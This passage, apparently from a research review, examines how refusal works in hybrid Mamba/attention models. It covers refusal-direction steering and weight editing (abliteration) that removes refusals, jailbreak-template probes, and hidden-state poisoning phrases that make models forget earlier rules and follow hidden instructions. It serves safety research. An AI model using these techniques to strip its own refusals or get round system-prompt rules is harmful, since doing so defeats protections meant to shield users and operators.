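Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that refusal depends more on the Mamba layers than on attention because there are more Mamba layers. Multiplying the average harmful-minus-harmless signal by the number of layers gives a total almost seven times as large for Mamba as for attention. But they edited only four Mamba layers, so the total over all 68 does not explain why that edit worked so well. Those four layers also seem to come before the edited attention calls, so the edit could have changed the input to later attention calls.

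Steering with a direction computed from the residual stream was unreliable. Weak steering lowered attack success from 36.7% to 1.7% with coherent text, but slightly stronger steering raised it to 88.3%, with nearly all replies still coherent. In the smaller Zamba2-2.7B, steering at the Mamba output lowered attack success only from 98.3% to 81.7%, and no tested strength at the attention output lowered it while keeping the text coherent. The larger model's strong results may therefore not hold across the family.

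### False alarms on harmless prompts

In the prefix-injection test, a linear probe triggered steering. It flagged every jailbroken harmful prompt and none of 100 harmless prompts, so steering caused no extra refusals of those. However, the harmless prompts had no jailbreak wording around them.

When Bosco and Srinivasan put harmless prompts into a jailbreak template, the probes at Zamba2's attention output and Mamba output flagged all of them. The probes were detecting the template instead of the harmful request. Retraining with harmless prompts in templates fixed the probe at the attention output, but the one at the Mamba output still flagged 100%. Retraining also fixed the same fault in the probes for Llama and Mistral. The RWKV-6 probe did not have this fault, even before retraining.

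The Mamba output therefore seems to be a good place to control refusal but a poor place to detect harm with a linear probe. If steering there were used as a defence, Zamba2 would refuse many harmless requests that used a jailbreak template. A probe at the attention output might be a better trigger for the steering.

### Qwen 3.5 and larger hybrids

In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 2B, a hybrid model. About 75% of its 24 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that compresses earlier tokens into a recurrent state, and the rest use full attention.

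Petrov computed several residual-stream directions per layer and edited the model's weights to remove them. When the harmless comparison prompts were general instructions, editing any one of six layers eliminated all ten refusals in the test. When the comparison prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, at least nine refusals remained.

Residual-stream directions can therefore control refusal in a model whose layers are mostly recurrent. The study does not show that a single direction is enough, since each edit removed several. It also covers only one small model and ten test prompts, and Petrov did not compare the linear-attention layers with the full-attention ones.

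Petrov argues that matching the topics failed because it made the difference between the averages too small to have an effect. But the usual removal formula scales the direction to length one, so its original size should not matter unless the code skipped that step. Matching may instead have failed because this model's refusals depend partly on recognising a dangerous topic, which the matched comparison subtracts out. The directions that worked may therefore represent topic as well as refusal.

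*Refusal Steering* provides some evidence from a much larger hybrid, the MoE model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, which also uses Gated DeltaNet in most of its layers. The model's steering vector correlates with its tendency to refuse, which suggests that a refusal direction can be read in a hybrid of that size.

### Hidden-state poisoning

A recurrent model has another possible weakness, because new text can overwrite the information stored in its state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that certain short phrases make Mamba lose information from earlier in the prompt. A hybrid should be less vulnerable, because its attention layers can still access the earlier tokens.

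The researchers measured the loss by giving models research abstracts, then a poisoning phrase, then more abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first set. Mamba-2.8B answered about 62% of the questions correctly without a phrase and about 55% on average with one, where guessing would give 50%. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, remained almost perfectly accurate.

Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, resisted phrases the researchers wrote by hand but failed badly against phrases they had optimised with access to a model's internals. Poisoning also made Jamba more likely to follow instructions an attacker had hidden in its input, an effect the researchers did not see in pure transformers.

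Le Mercier and colleagues warn that a poisoned model could forget safety rules given earlier in a conversation. Their benchmarks measure lost information and obedience to hidden instructions, not refusal of harmful requests, so they provide no evidence that poisoning removes refusal.

Poisoning seems unlikely to erase refusal learned in training, because that behavior is stored in the model's weights. A poisoning phrase placed after a harmful request might also erase the request, leaving the model unable to answer it. Rules in a system prompt are more vulnerable, since an attacker could put the phrase between the rules and the request. To test this, researchers could give a model a rule it follows only when told to, then compare how often it breaks the rule after a poisoning phrase and after neutral text of the same length.
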